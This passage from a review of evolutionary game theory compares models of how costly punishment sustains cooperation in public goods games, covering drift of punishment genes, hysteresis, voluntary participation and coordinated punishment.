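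Hintze and Adami attribute the difference from earlier models partly to letting players punish with some probability, whereas in most models a player either always punishes or never does. But a defector expects the same fines from players who all punish half the time as from a population in which half the players always punish, so the expected payoffs don't support this explanation. The return, the size of the fine and the supply of mutations matter more.

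### A gene that drifts

Cooperation at a return of 4.5 does not mean that selection maintains punishment there. Across all the fines, costs and returns tested, the average probability of punishing never exceeded 0.5, the average that random mutation alone would produce. Just below the transition, most players rarely punished. Above it, the probabilities of punishing were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for a gene that no longer affects its carrier's success. Hintze and Adami therefore describe punishment as a catalyst that helps a population change from defection to cooperation, after which the gene drifts.

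The two papers interpret one result differently. At a return of 4, when fines are heavy and cost the punisher little, both report an average probability of punishing near 0.5. That average could arise from drift or from alternating periods of severe and lenient punishment. The variance helps distinguish these explanations, because uniformly random numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12. *Darwinian Evolution of Cooperation via Punishment in the "Public Goods" Game* says the variance showed that the gene was not drifting, but in the longer paper Hintze and Adami wrote that it showed the gene was not under selection.

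The payoffs support the later interpretation, because a contributor who punishes never earns more than one who does not. If players defect 5 per cent of the time, always punishing lowers a player's payoff by 0.01 per game, compared with an average payoff of about 3.8 at a return of 5. Selection against punishment is then very weak, and mutation can keep the average level of punishment at around 40 per cent. If nearly everyone defects, the loss rises to almost 0.2 per game and selection removes punishment.

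This seems to conflict with Hintze and Adami's expectation that when defectors return, selection will favour punishment again and bring the punishers back. When there are more defectors, punishment benefits everyone else more, but it also lowers the punisher's own payoff more. Punishment probably recovers because mutation keeps producing players who punish, and selection removes them more slowly as defectors become rarer.

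Wang and colleagues compared their results with neutral drift, under which players would contribute half of the time and punish half of the time. At a return of 4, players contributed 70 per cent of the time, so selection favoured contributing, and the control shows that this was partly because punishment was possible. Players never punished more than half of the time, so selection did not favour punishment, even though punishment supported cooperation in these simulations.

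The result therefore depends on a steady supply of mutations. With 1,024 players and a mutation rate of 2 per cent, about 20 new values of the punishment gene appear in every generation. Like Traulsen and colleagues, Adami and colleagues hold that the sceptics' calculations for rare mutations apply only when the mutation rate is below roughly 1/N², where N is the number of players. For 1,024 players, that is about one in a million. Adami and colleagues argue that real populations, even of bacteria, mutate too often for these calculations to apply, and that simulations are needed instead.

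The 2010 paper compared mutation rates of 0.1, 1 and 2 per cent. At lower rates, the transition occurred at lower returns and there was more cooperation, so contributors did not survive merely because mutation was frequent. But even the lowest rate is about a thousand times the limit. If mutations were rare enough, everyone in a cooperative population would punish with the same probability at any one time, and drift would occasionally replace that probability with another random value. At a return of 4 and a fine of 0.8, defectors can invade if the value is below 0.25. About one replacement in four would therefore let defectors invade, and cooperation would eventually collapse much as the sceptics describe.

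### Two stable states and the effect of history

If both defection and cooperation can resist small disturbances, the state of a population should depend on its past. Hintze and Adami compare this to water that stays liquid below its freezing point until a crystal forms. A population of defectors may likewise persist after the return has become high enough for cooperation, because it lacks an initial group of contributors who punish. Physicists call such states metastable, and they call it hysteresis when a system changes at one point as conditions rise and at another as they fall.

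To test for this, Hintze and Adami slowly raised the return during a simulation and then slowly lowered it, averaging over 100 runs. In the version that Adami and colleagues describe, with a mutation rate of 1 per cent, populations switched to cooperation at a return of about 4.7 on the way up and back to defection at about 4.2 on the way down. Between those values, two populations with the same rules, fines and returns could differ because only one had started out cooperating. The effect was far weaker without punishment. The 2012 paper reports some of it, whereas the later review calls it essentially absent.

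The range from 4.2 to 4.7 is much narrower than the range from 1 to 6 that the payoffs allow when contributors always punish. Actual punishment rates were lower, and with π at 0.5 the calculated range shrinks to 3 to 5.5. Mutation probably narrows it further, because it keeps supplying contributors who can start a transition and defectors who can end one. The test confirms that history matters, but it does not show a population sustaining cooperation at the low returns that the formula permits.

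Hintze and Adami expect populations near the critical point to alternate between cooperation and defection. When cooperation prevails, the punishment gene drifts. If the average probability of punishing falls far enough, the critical synergy rises above the actual return and defectors take over. They conclude that no strategy is ever stable in this region. This is weaker than the claim in the revised paper's discussion that cooperation can be stable even though nobody ever punishes. The two claims are consistent only if "stable" means able to withstand a limited number of defectors for a limited time.

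They also liken unused punishment to nuclear deterrence, though the comparison is loose because players in the model can't anticipate punishment. Cooperation persists as long as enough players still carry genes for punishing, because the few defectors who arise by mutation are then fined and leave fewer offspring.

*The evolution of punishing institutions* (2020) also links punishment to a phase transition of this kind. In its model, which adds a second public goods game where players contribute to punishment, punishment evolves more easily close to the transition.

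### How high the return must be

With a return of 4.15 in a group of five, contributors get back 83 per cent of what they put in, so punishment only has to make up for the remaining 17 per cent. Adami and colleagues acknowledge that punishment plays a significant role only when the return is close to the critical point. To give contributors the same share in a group of twenty, contributions would have to be multiplied more than sixteenfold. The laboratory game with six players and a tripled pot returns only 50 per cent to the contributor. With a fine of 0.8 in that game, more than 62 per cent of the players would have to punish to make defection unprofitable, but drift alone would lead only 50 per cent to punish.

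If half of the players punish, the critical synergy is (k + 1)(1 − β/2), where k + 1 is the group size and β is the fine. This is 60 per cent of the group size with a fine of 0.8, and 50 per cent with a fine of 1, the heaviest Hintze and Adami tried. In the simulations the transition came at a higher synergy, because selection pushed punishment well below one half while defectors were common.

High returns are therefore needed partly because the fines are light. With the heavier fines of Hauert and colleagues, punishers need to make up only 10 per cent of players to deter defection at a return of 3, and a drifting punishment gene would easily meet that requirement. But such punishment also costs the punisher six times as much, so selection would remove it faster while defectors were common, and a lone contributor who always punished could invade only at a return above 11. Hintze and Adami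 did not simulate this combination, so their results do not show whether a population with evolving probabilities of punishing could keep up cooperation at a return of 3 if the fines were heavy enough.

### The comparison with magnetism

Adami and Hintze (2017), in *Thermodynamics of Evolutionary Games*, used the physics of magnets to look for an exact formula for these transitions. They used the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism in which atoms in a row each point up or down and respond to their neighbours. Up stands for contributing and down for defecting, so the magnetisation, the share pointing up minus the share pointing down, measures cooperation. Temperature, T, stands for the randomness with which players adopt strategies with lower payoffs.

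They concede that cooperation would rarely produce a return as high as the size of the group in nature, which is why they turned to punishment. In their model players stand in a row and play in groups of three with the neighbours on either side. A first calculation maximised the payoff of the whole row and put the transition at a return of 1, as if there were no dilemma. Evolution rewards individuals and not populations, so they recalculated for a single player between two neighbours. Without punishment the result is

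magnetisation = tanh[(r/3 − 1)/(2T)]

This is negative below a return of 3 and positive above it, so the transition comes where the return equals the group size, as in the well-mixed game. Their formula with punishment implies a transition at

r = 3[1 − β/2 + 2T ln cosh(β/4T)]

The first part, 3(1 − β/2), is the critical synergy for groups of three in which half of the players punish. It equals 1.8 for a fine of 0.8. The last term raises this to about 2.3 at the temperature Adami and Hintze used, T = 0.2. This term arises because the calculation gives more weight to combinations of neighbours that suit the player in the middle, so defectors tend to have neighbours who don't punish. As T approaches zero, the transition returns to 3 whatever the fine, which is implausible for players who cannot choose their neighbours.

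Adami and Hintze report that simulations with 1,024 players in a ring agreed closely with the formula. They conclude that a fine acts like a magnetic field, which lines up atoms in one direction, and that the transition depends on the fine but not on the cost of punishing. The cost drops out, as it does from the critical synergy, because a punishing contributor pays as much as a punishing defector with the same neighbours. They also suggest that the analogy explains hysteresis, but hysteresis requires two levels of cooperation at the same return, and their formula gives only one.

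The model also has little bearing on whether punishment can last under random mixing, because its players have fixed neighbours and do not copy each other. At each update, one player compares its current strategy with a randomly chosen alternative, so a strategy that has disappeared can return at any time. This removes the drift to extinction that the sceptical argument depends on.

*Emergence of Cooperation in the thermodynamic limit* (Sarkar and Benjamin, 2018) corrects Adami and Hintze's method as applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player game in which each player can pay a cost to give the other a benefit. Adami and Hintze's formula depends only on the benefit minus the cost, and it fails in two simple cases. If cooperating costs nothing, players have no reason to prefer either strategy, but the formula predicts a majority of defectors. If the cost equals the benefit, defecting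 still gives a higher payoff, but the formula predicts an even split. Sarkar and Benjamin's version depends on the cost alone and gives the right answer in both cases.

Benjamin and Sarkar (2019), in *Triggers for cooperative behavior in the thermodynamic limit*, then applied Adami and Hintze's Prisoner's Dilemma method to a two-player public goods game and got the absurd result that heavier fines increase defection. This happened because magnets settle into low-energy states, and Adami and Hintze had used payoffs as energies without reversing their sign, so the method favoured strategies with low payoffs. Their single-player calculation for the public goods game does reverse the sign, so the error undermines their treatment of the Prisoner's Dilemma but not their public goods formula. Benjamin and Krishnan U M, in *Nash equilibrium mapping vs Hamiltonian dynamics vs Darwinian evolution*,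 later compared several such methods with agent-based simulations.

Benjamin and Sarkar's own formula agrees with the critical synergy. For contributions of 1, a return of r and a fine of β on every defector, it becomes

magnetisation = tanh[(r − 2(1 − β))/(4T)]

The transition comes at r = 2(1 − β), exactly the critical synergy for a group of two in which everyone punishes. The fine in their game is automatic and nobody pays to impose it, so second-order free-riding cannot undermine punishment.

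## The argument that freedom to abstain lets punishers take over

In all the models so far, everyone has to take part, but many joint efforts are optional. Someone who distrusts the other members of a hunt, for example, can gather mushrooms instead. When Hauert and colleagues let their 100 players abstain, the population consisted of punishers 72 per cent of the time, with the same return, group size and fines that led to permanent defection in the compulsory game.

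### How staying out changes the payoffs

A non-participant abstains from the game and earns a fixed payoff σ, whatever the others do. Only the participants share the pot. If only one member of a group wants to play, the game does not take place and that player also earns σ. Hauert and colleagues assume that σ lies between 0, which each participant earns if all defect, and r − 1, which each earns if all contribute. With a return of r = 3, the range is 0 to 2, and they set σ at 1.

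Abstention makes groups smaller, and this can remove the dilemma. A contribution of 1 returns r/S to the player who makes it, where S is the number of participants. At a return of 3:

| Participants | Return on own contribution | Net gain from contributing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| 4 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

In a pair, a contributor who meets a defector ends with 0.5 and the defector with 1.5. If both contributed, each would end with 2. So defectors still earn more than the contributors in their own group, but in a pair they would do better by contributing. In a large population that forms groups of five, contributors earn more on average than defectors once more than about 46 per cent of people stay out.

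### One turn of the cycle

The table shows the changes that abstention makes possible in a very large population, with n = 5, r = 3, σ = 1, a fine of 1 per punisher and a punishment cost of 0.3. The last column gives a punisher's payoff when punishers are too rare to affect anyone else's average.

| Population | Cooperator | Defector | Non-participant | Rare punisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all cooperators | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
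| Half cooperators, half defectors | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Almost all defectors | −0.4 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| 80% non-participants, 10% cooperators, 10% defectors | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.98 |
| 80% non-participants, 20% cooperators, hardly any defectors | 1.59 | 1.39 | 1.0 | 1.59 |

Defectors invade the cooperators, as in the compulsory game. As cooperators become scarce, defectors earn less, and once they earn less than the payoff of 1 for staying out, non-participants spread until most groups have only two or three participants. Players now do better by contributing, so cooperators recover, groups grow again, and defectors return.

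A punisher earns 1.2 less than a cooperator among defectors, but only 0.12 less in the fourth row and almost the same in the fifth. Punishers can therefore enter when most people are abstaining, because there is hardly anyone to fine. Once they have entered, they can stop the cycle. If the contributing fifth of the population in the last row were punishers instead of cooperators, a new defector would expect fines of 0.8 and earn 0.59 instead of 1.39.

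### Fowler's model and its correction

The political scientist James Fowler proposed this route to punishment. Fowler (2005), in *Altruistic punishment and the origin of cooperation*, described a large population in which each contributor pays c and adds b to a good that all participants share. Every participant therefore receives B = b(x_C + x_P)/(1 − x_N), where x_N is the share of non-participants. Punishers fine defectors, and also fine cooperators for failing to punish, at a fraction α of the full rate. The payoffs are:

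- cooperator: B − c − αpx_P
- defector: B − px_P
- punisher: B − c − kx_D − αkx_C
- non-participant: σ

A defector's fines total p if everybody else punishes, and a punisher's costs total k if everybody else defects.

Fowler proved that a population of punishers is the only one that no small group of newcomers can invade, provided b − c > σ and p > c. Non-participants invade defectors, contributors invade non-participants, and defectors invade cooperators. Punishers can repel defectors as long as these make up less than (p − c)/(k + p) of the population, which is one third for b = 3, c = 1, p = 2 and k = 1. They can also repel a small group of cooperators, however small α is, because the two types would otherwise earn the same and any fine leaves the cooperators with less. If punishers detect only a fraction q of defectors, the condition on the fine becomes pq > c.

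Boyd and Richerson claimed that punishment can stabilise cooperation or "anything else". Fowler limited this claim, concluding that when people are free to leave, punishers can spread and persist only if the behaviour they enforce yields more than staying out. People would therefore abandon a norm that made everyone worse off than a non-participant.

Fowler's argument depends heavily on two assumptions that Hauert and colleagues rejected. In his formula, a lone contributor among non-participants earns b − c, or 2 in the example, the same as if the whole population had contributed. A person hunting alone would thus do as well as each member of a full hunting party. His punishers also fine cooperators when there are no defectors, although nobody could then tell a cooperator from a punisher. Without these fines, the two types earn the same and drift is possible again.

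Brandt, Hauert and Sigmund (2006), in *Punishing and abstaining for public goods*, replaced Fowler's payoffs with those of an explicit public goods game and found two possible outcomes, depending on the population's starting point. The population could settle into a mixture of punishers and cooperators in which nobody would gain by switching strategy alone (a Nash equilibrium), or it could cycle forever among cooperators, defectors and non-participants, with no punishers.

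The replicator equation explains why rare punishers cannot break into the cycle. Under the payoffs of the example, the ratio of punishers to cooperators changes at a rate of

growth rate of x_P/x_C = −(n − 1)γx_D

This is never positive, so punishers decline relative to cooperators, as they do in the compulsory game. Abstention thus kept the population from getting stuck in defection but did not allow rare punishers to invade, at least in an infinitely large population.

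### One hundred players who may abstain

Hauert and colleagues therefore modelled finite populations, with the same Moran process and selection strength as in their compulsory game. When mutations are very rare, the population again moves between states in which everyone is the same type. A lone non-participant takes over a population of defectors with probability 0.25. A lone cooperator or punisher takes over a population of non-participants with probability of about 0.07. The first contributor has nobody to play with and earns the same as everyone else, but if a second appears by chance, the two sometimes meet and earn 2 each.

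Without defectors, cooperators and punishers have identical payoffs, so they are equally likely to replace the non-participants. If cooperators do, defectors usually replace them and the cycle starts again, but about one time in nine punishers take over by drift first. A population of non-participants therefore has a 5 in 9 chance of being taken over by punishers before defectors take over again.

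At a mutation rate of 0.001, defectors last only about 120 generations on average before a successful non-participant appears, whereas in the compulsory game a successful punisher takes about twenty million generations to appear. Punishers last about 3,000 generations, because only a cooperator who spreads by drift can readily displace them. Punishers are common in the long run because populations reach that state easily and stay there for a long time, though it still breaks down occasionally.

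The table gives the share of time each type makes up the population in four versions of the game. The average payoff in the last column follows from these shares, since players earn 2 each in a population of contributors, 1 in a population of non-participants and 0 in a population of defectors.

| Version | Punishers | Cooperators | Non-participants | Defectors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
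| Voluntary, with punishment | 72% | 14% | 9% | 5% | 1.81 |
| Voluntary, punishers also fine non-participants | 40% | 24% | 28% | 8% | 1.56 |
| Voluntary, without punishment | – | 39% | 48% | 13% | 1.26 |
| Compulsory, with punishment | 0% | 0% | – | 100% | 0 |

Non-participants make up the population only 9 per cent of the time in the first version, but as García and Traulsen stress, cooperation depends on them because they are the population's way out of defection.

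Fining non-participants makes punishers more secure once they are established, but less likely to become established. A lone punisher in a group of non-participants has to fine four people, at a total cost of 1.2, and its probability of taking over falls from about 0.07 to 0.005. Most punisher populations then arise by drift from cooperators instead. The additional coercion therefore reduces cooperation, and the title *Via Freedom to Coercion* refers to this paradox.

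Fowler's fines on cooperators who fail to punish mattered little. Hauert and colleagues allowed these fines only in groups that contained a defector, and punishers, cooperators and defectors are seldom present together when mutations are rare. The cooperators who undermine punishment spread when there are no defectors, so they are not fined.

The size of the ordinary fine also matters less than in the compulsory game. With Hintze and Adami's lighter punishment, punishers still prevail about two-thirds of the time in the same calculation. Punishers enter when there is nobody to fine, so the fine only has to keep defectors out afterwards.

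A cost of being ready to punish hurts punishers more. If they lose 0.05 per game even when there are no defectors, cooperators replace them more often, and punishers' share of the time falls from 72 to about 58 per cent. The result therefore does not require an exact tie between cooperators and punishers, but it does require that non-participants and defectors never punish, as this model assumes.

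### Why infinite populations give a different answer

*Public Goods with Punishment and Abstaining in Finite and Infinite Populations* (Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues, 2008) compares infinite and finite populations and attributes the difference in outcomes to chance. In the replicator equation, which describes infinite populations, a strategy's share can shrink but never reach zero. Some defectors therefore survive throughout the cycle, and punishers always have a slightly lower payoff than cooperators. In a population of 100, the last defector can disappear. Punishers and cooperators then have equal payoffs until a mutation brings defectors back, and punishers sometimes take over by chance.

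Chance has the opposite effect once punishers are established. An infinitely large population with enough punishers stays cooperative unless something disturbs it. In a finite population, chance eventually replaces the punishers with cooperators who don't punish, and cooperation then collapses. A finite population therefore moves between the two outcomes that Brandt and colleagues found, so the question is how long it spends in each.

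When mutations are rare enough, finite populations behave less like an infinite one as they grow. As the population rises from 100 players to 1,000, a lone cooperator's chance of replacing the punishers falls tenfold, to 0.001, while a lone punisher's chance of taking over from non-participants falls only by about two-thirds, to about 0.024. So punishers still take over fairly easily and are replaced much less often. In *The Emergence of Altruistic Punishment*, an earlier draft of the same study, Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007) report that, with a fine of 2 and a cost of 1 per punisher, punishers held the population 67 per cent of the time at 100 players and more than 80 per cent at 1,000.

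This calculation still depends on mutations being rare, and they must be rarer in larger populations. If the mutation rate stays fixed as the population grows, defectors are always present and the replicator equation describes the dynamics better. Under that equation, punishers prevail only if they start out common. However, the published study reports that punishers also prevailed in simulations with substantial mutation rates.

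The freedom to abstain makes the greatest difference when selection is strong enough for players to copy success fairly reliably. According to the draft, punishers lose their lead in the voluntary game only when selection is very weak. But weak selection can also let them dominate the compulsory game, because a lone punisher's losses then have little effect on whom others copy.

### When leaving is no way out

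In *When Does Optional Participation Allow the Evolution of Cooperation?* (2009), the anthropologists Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd objected that every step of the cycle depends on payoffs that Hauert and colleagues chose, and that a different joint effort might have different payoffs. Their model showed that voluntary participation does not always allow punishers to succeed. Their success depends on what non-participants earn and on the payoffs from the joint effort.

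Defectors must earn less than people who stay out, or nobody will have a reason to leave a population of defectors. This holds if taking part uses up time, as when hunters who slack off still spend the day away from their gardens. It fails if defectors can tend their gardens and then claim some of the meat. In the example, they would earn the outside payoff of 1 as well as a share of the pot. People who stayed out could then never earn more than defectors, and could spread among them only by drift.

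Participants must also be able to keep the benefits to themselves. Raiders can keep the cattle they steal, but an army that defends a village protects everyone there, including those who stay at home. A villager who refuses to fight is therefore a defector, even if they spend the time on something else. Hauert and colleagues accept that this limit applies to preserving the climate, since nobody can opt out of that.

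The argument requires the joint effort to be profitable even when very few people contribute. In the standard game, two contributors earn as much per head as five, which is why a pair can start to spread among non-participants. But warfare, irrigation and hunting large animals often need many people. Suppose the pot triples only if at least four players contribute, and contributions are otherwise lost. Two or three contributors who meet then lose 1 each, while everyone who stays out earns 1. Contributors would have to make up about 71 per cent of the population before they earned more than non-participants. Non-participants would still replace defectors, but the population would then be stuck without a joint effort, and punishers would be no better than cooperators at starting one.

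*Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* (2022), a simulation study that adds competition between groups, points out that the outside payoff can also work against punishers, because they may leave the game just as defectors do. The remaining defectors then face fewer fines and can spread, so the punishers who stay give up more of their payoff to punish. In the standard model this danger is small once punishers are common, because they earn 2 by playing and only 1 by leaving.

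### Non-participants who help or harm the public good

People who leave a joint effort can still help or harm those who remain. Patients who switch to private doctors shorten the queues at public hospitals, and an expert who leaves a knowledge-sharing group makes it less useful. Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) added such effects to the voluntary game in *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment*. Each non-participant earns σ₁ and changes the pot by σ₂ after the contributions are multiplied. Both values range from −1 to 1, and the original game has σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = 0. Players follow the pairwise imitation rule with a selection strength of 1, and the other payoffs are the same as in the example.

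Punishers dominated the population 86 per cent of the time at a return of 3 when non-participants had no effect on the pot. They dominated more than half of the time at any return of at least 2, which is also the lowest return at which full contribution matches an outside payoff of 1. The return needed for punishers to dominate more than half of the time fell to about 1.4 if each non-participant added 1 to the pot, and rose above 3 if each took 1 away.

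| Outside payoff σ₁ | Effect on the pot σ₂ | Result at r = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Punishers 86% |
| 1 | 1 | Punishers 88% |
| 1 | −1 | Punishers 13%, non-participants 85% |
| 0.5 | 0 | Punishers 86% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Defectors 100% |
| 0.5 | −1 | Punishers most common |

Helpful non-participants can thus destroy cooperation when they earn too little. In a group with three non-participants, two defectors each receive 1.5 from the pot even though no one contributes. If non-participants earn only 0.5, defectors have no reason to leave, and the cycle stops at defection. If non-participants earn 1, the cycle continues, because defectors receive less help in groups with fewer non-participants and still earn less than non-participants overall.

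Harmful non-participants cause trouble at a later stage, when contributors try to replace them. If two contributors are in a group with three harmful non-participants, the pot shrinks from 6 to 3 and each contributor ends with 0.5, which is less than an outside payoff of 1. Contributors therefore struggle to spread, and the population mostly stays out. A lone punisher's chance of taking over from non-participants was only 0.015. When the outside payoff was 0.5, contributors gave up less by playing, the chance of takeover rose to 0.05, and punishers prevailed again.

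Song and colleagues explain these results with a test called risk dominance, which asks which of two strategies earns more on average if every possible mixture of the two in a group is equally likely. For groups of five, non-participants win against defectors if σ₁ is above about 0.6σ₂, and punishers win against non-participants if σ₁ is below r − 1 + 0.6σ₂. Together the two conditions are

0.6σ₂ < σ₁ < r − 1 + 0.6σ₂

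This is the range that Hauert and colleagues assumed for the outside payoff, shifted by the average effect of non-participants on those who play. It predicts most of the thresholds well, including the return of 1.4 for helpful non-participants, but it underestimates the required return when non-participants do harm. With σ₁ = 1 and σ₂ = −1, it predicts a required return of 2.6, but punishers remained rare at 3, because winning on average is not enough if they take over too seldom.

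The lower limit also helps to settle a discrepancy between two versions of the study. With σ₂ = −1, punishers can persist even if staying out carries a small penalty, because the damage also hurts defectors. In the preprint of the same title, Song, Shen and colleagues (2025) report that punishment fails at an outside payoff of about −0.9, whereas the published article gives −0.3. According to the formula, defectors have the advantage over non-participants when the outside payoff is below −0.6, so the published figure is more plausible.

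Song and colleagues also drew 10,000 sets of parameter values at random, with returns between 1 and 5 and fines up to 5 per punisher. When the payoff for staying out was negative, defectors almost always took over and the share of punishers stayed close to zero. When it was positive, punishers dominated in some cases and almost disappeared in others, depending largely on how non-participants affected the pot.

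## The argument that shared or coordinated punishment can last

In most of the models so far, punishers fine every defector they meet and pay for each fine themselves, whatever the rest of the group does. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, argue that this assumption creates the problem. They cite ethnographic evidence that people first gossip about an offender, hold back unless most of the group approves, and then usually punish together. Punishers who behave this way don't have to punish four defectors alone.

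Sharing punishment saves most when one punisher is enough to deter a free-rider. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015) gives the example of a group of 25 whose members each punish with a probability of 10 per cent. A free-rider then has about a 90 per cent chance of meeting at least one punisher, which in that model can be enough to make the free-rider contribute. In the basic game, however, each punisher adds another fine, so punishing only one time in ten cuts both the cost and the deterrent by nine-tenths.

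### Contributors who take turns by chance

*Probabilistic sharing solves the problem of costly punishment* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2014) studies a game with two strategies, contributing and defecting. After contributing, each contributor becomes a punisher for that round with probability p. If a group has at least one punisher, every defector in it pays a fine of β, regardless of the number of punishers. The punishers split a cost equal to the sum of the fines. A single punisher among four defectors therefore pays 4β, while two punishers facing three defectors pay 1.5β each.

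Let f be the share of contributors in a very large population. A defector expects to lose F = β[1 − (1 − pf)^(n−1)], where the square bracket is the chance that at least one co-player punishes. The two strategies then compare as follows:

contributor's payoff − defector's payoff = F[1 − (1 − f)/f] − (1 − r/n)

The last term is the net cost of contributing, and (1 − f)/f is the number of defectors per contributor. Together, contributors lose exactly as much by punishing as defectors lose by being punished. If defectors are in the majority, the average contributor therefore loses more than the average defector, and punishment makes contributing even less attractive. Contributors can increase their share of the population only if they start with more than half of it.

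Full cooperation can resist a few defectors if β[1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)] exceeds 1 − r/n. With n = 5, r = 3 and a fine of 1, this requires contributors to punish at least 12 per cent of the time. Full defection is always stable as well, so the game becomes a coordination game, in which players do best by doing what most others do. The formula gives these starting shares of contributors, above which the population moves to full cooperation:

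| Probability of punishing (p) | Fine of 0.5 | Fine of 1 | Fine of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 63% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 67% | 58% |
| 0.25 | none | 77% | 63% |
| 0.1 | none | none | 78% |

These shares are high mostly because punishment is so costly. If a fine of 1 cost the punishers only 0.3 in total, the break-even share at p = 0.5 would fall from 67 to about 45 per cent.

Taking turns to punish does not itself help in a well-mixed population, since cooperation needs the fewest initial contributors when everyone punishes every time. Chen and colleagues found that moderate punishment helped only when players had fixed neighbours on a grid. With a synergy factor of 4 and a fine of 2, contributors on the grid who punished half of the time drove out defectors, while those who always or never punished lost to defectors.

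All contributors in the model have the same probability p of punishing, and none can decline a turn. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume away second-order free-riding to ask whether punishment can work even when punishers lose as much as they take from defectors. In a population with 80 per cent contributors, a fine of 1 and p = 0.5, a contributor who always declined would save about 0.22 per game, and the others would still deter the defectors. On the grid, the researchers also tried permanent roles, so that some contributors always punished and others never did. The two kinds formed separate clusters, and defectors beat both.

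Punishment by turns is therefore stable once it is common, but only against defectors and only if something outside the model makes contributors take their turn. It cannot spread when rare. The model also cannot show whether selection favours punishing, because p, the probability of punishing, is fixed. When Hintze and Adami let this probability evolve, its average never exceeded the level that mutation alone would produce.

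### Punishing only when others do

People may also decide whether to punish after seeing what others do. *Conditional punishment is a double-edged sword in promoting cooperation* cites an experiment in which players punished more when others in their group did. Its model adds a conditional punisher to the usual cooperators, defectors and unconditional punishers. This player contributes and pays 0.05 per game to watch the others, but punishes only if the group contains at least H unconditional punishers. Each player who punishes fines every defector 1, and those who punish share a cost of 0.7 per defector.

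Sharing a fixed cost of punishment helps punishers only when there are others in the group to share it. When four punishers fine a defector, each pays less than 0.18, compared with 0.3 in Hauert and colleagues' model. A lone punisher among four defectors pays the full 2.8 and ends with a payoff of −3.2, twice the loss in that model.

With groups of five and a synergy factor of 3, a very large population ended either with defectors only or with a mixture of cooperators and unconditional punishers. Without conditional punishers, 51.5 per cent of all possible starting mixtures led to the cooperative outcome. Adding conditional punishers raised this share to 62.3 per cent at a threshold of H = 1 but lowered it to 44.0 per cent at H = 3.

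If 30 per cent of the population are unconditional punishers, a conditional punisher meets at least one of them in 76 per cent of groups, but at least three in only 8 per cent. With a threshold of one, a single unconditional punisher can prompt several conditional punishers to act. With a threshold of three, conditional punishers rarely act and are mostly cooperators who lose some of their payoff to monitoring.

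Conditional punishers probably account for only part of the gain at H = 1. Adding a fourth strategy lowers the average share of defectors in the starting mixtures from a third to a quarter, which by itself helps cooperation. The loss at H = 3 occurred despite this advantage.

In simulations with 100 players, contributors outnumbered defectors on average at H = 1 across a broad range of mutation rates, and defectors outnumbered contributors at H = 3. But with strict copying and very rare mutation, defectors made up the whole population in the calculation. Conditional punishers are not sustained in any of the three senses. Once defectors disappear, conditional punishers still lose payoff by watching and cooperators do not, so selection removes the punishers. The unconditional punishers remain stable against defectors but can still disappear through drift.

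### Signals, a quorum and a falling cost

Boyd and colleagues combine conditional punishment with a signal that shows players in advance how many others are willing to punish. Their groups of 18 form at random and stay together for 25 rounds on average. A contribution costs c and produces a total benefit of b, and they mostly compare b = 2c with b = 4c (synergy factors of 2 and 4). Players inherit only whether they are punishers, and they decide whether to contribute based on the threat of punishment.

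The first round has three stages:

1. Each punisher pays 1.5c to signal a willingness to punish.
2. Punishers contribute if at least τ other members have signalled. Otherwise they defect, as non-punishers do.
3. If there are enough signallers, the punishers together impose a fine of 1.5c on each defector. Each of n_P punishers pays 1.5c/n_P² per defector.

In later rounds, both types contribute if the group punished defectors the last time anyone defected. Players still fail to contribute 10 per cent of the time, and the punishers fine them for it.

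In the third stage, the cost of punishing a defector falls steeply as punishers join, from 1.5c for one punisher to 0.375c each for two and about 0.09c each for four. The group's total cost also falls, from 1.5c to 0.75c and then to 0.375c, because a heavily outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt anyone. If the total cost stayed the same regardless of the number of punishers, punishers would have to be far more common before punishment became stable.

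In a group with exactly four punishers, a threshold of τ = 3 and b = 2c, the 14 non-punishers defect in the first round, and each punisher ends it about 3.5c down after paying for the signal and the fines. Nearly everyone contributes after that, and each punisher gains about 0.6c per round, which puts each about 11c ahead after 25 rounds. If one of the four had been a non-punisher, the other three would not have punished and that player would have earned nothing, so punishing is in the interest of each of the four. With only two punishers and a threshold of τ = 1, the fines cost so much that each would end about 6c behind.

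A punisher gains from punishing only in groups with exactly enough punishers. With fewer, the signal is wasted, and with more, the others could have punished without it. With a threshold of 3, a punisher's chance of being indispensable is only 0.4 per cent when punishers make up 2 per cent of the population. The chance rises to about 25 per cent when they make up 18 per cent, and is close to zero when they make up 60 per cent.

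This gives the model a stable mixture of punishers and non-punishers, which the basic game lacks. If punishers become somewhat scarcer than in the mixture, more of them are indispensable and their payoffs rise above those of non-punishers, while if they become more common, fewer are indispensable and their payoffs fall. At b = 2c such a mixture exists only for thresholds of 3 or more, whereas at b = 4c it exists for every threshold above 0. A higher threshold raises the share of punishers in the mixture, but the population also needs more punishers to reach that mixture.

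Boyd and colleagues also tested two ways of cheating. A liar signals but never punishes. The signal must cost enough to make lying unprofitable, as it does in all their reported results. A second-order free-rider contributes in the first round if enough others have signalled, but neither signals nor punishes. These players replace the ordinary non-punishers because they avoid the first fines, but the punishers' share stays roughly the same. Groups without enough punishers still lose the benefits of cooperation.

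Coordinated punishment is thus stable once common, even against second-order free-riders, because selection itself keeps punishers in the mixture. The share of time a finite population would spend in this mixture, which is the measure Hauert and colleagues used, would depend on how often chance produced enough punishers to start it.

Punishers cannot spread when they are rare if groups form at random. A rare punisher usually finds no one else signalling, so they lose 1.5c and get nothing in return. Someone willing to punish alone (τ = 0) could invade only if cooperation were so profitable that their own share of the benefit covered the cost of punishing everyone else.

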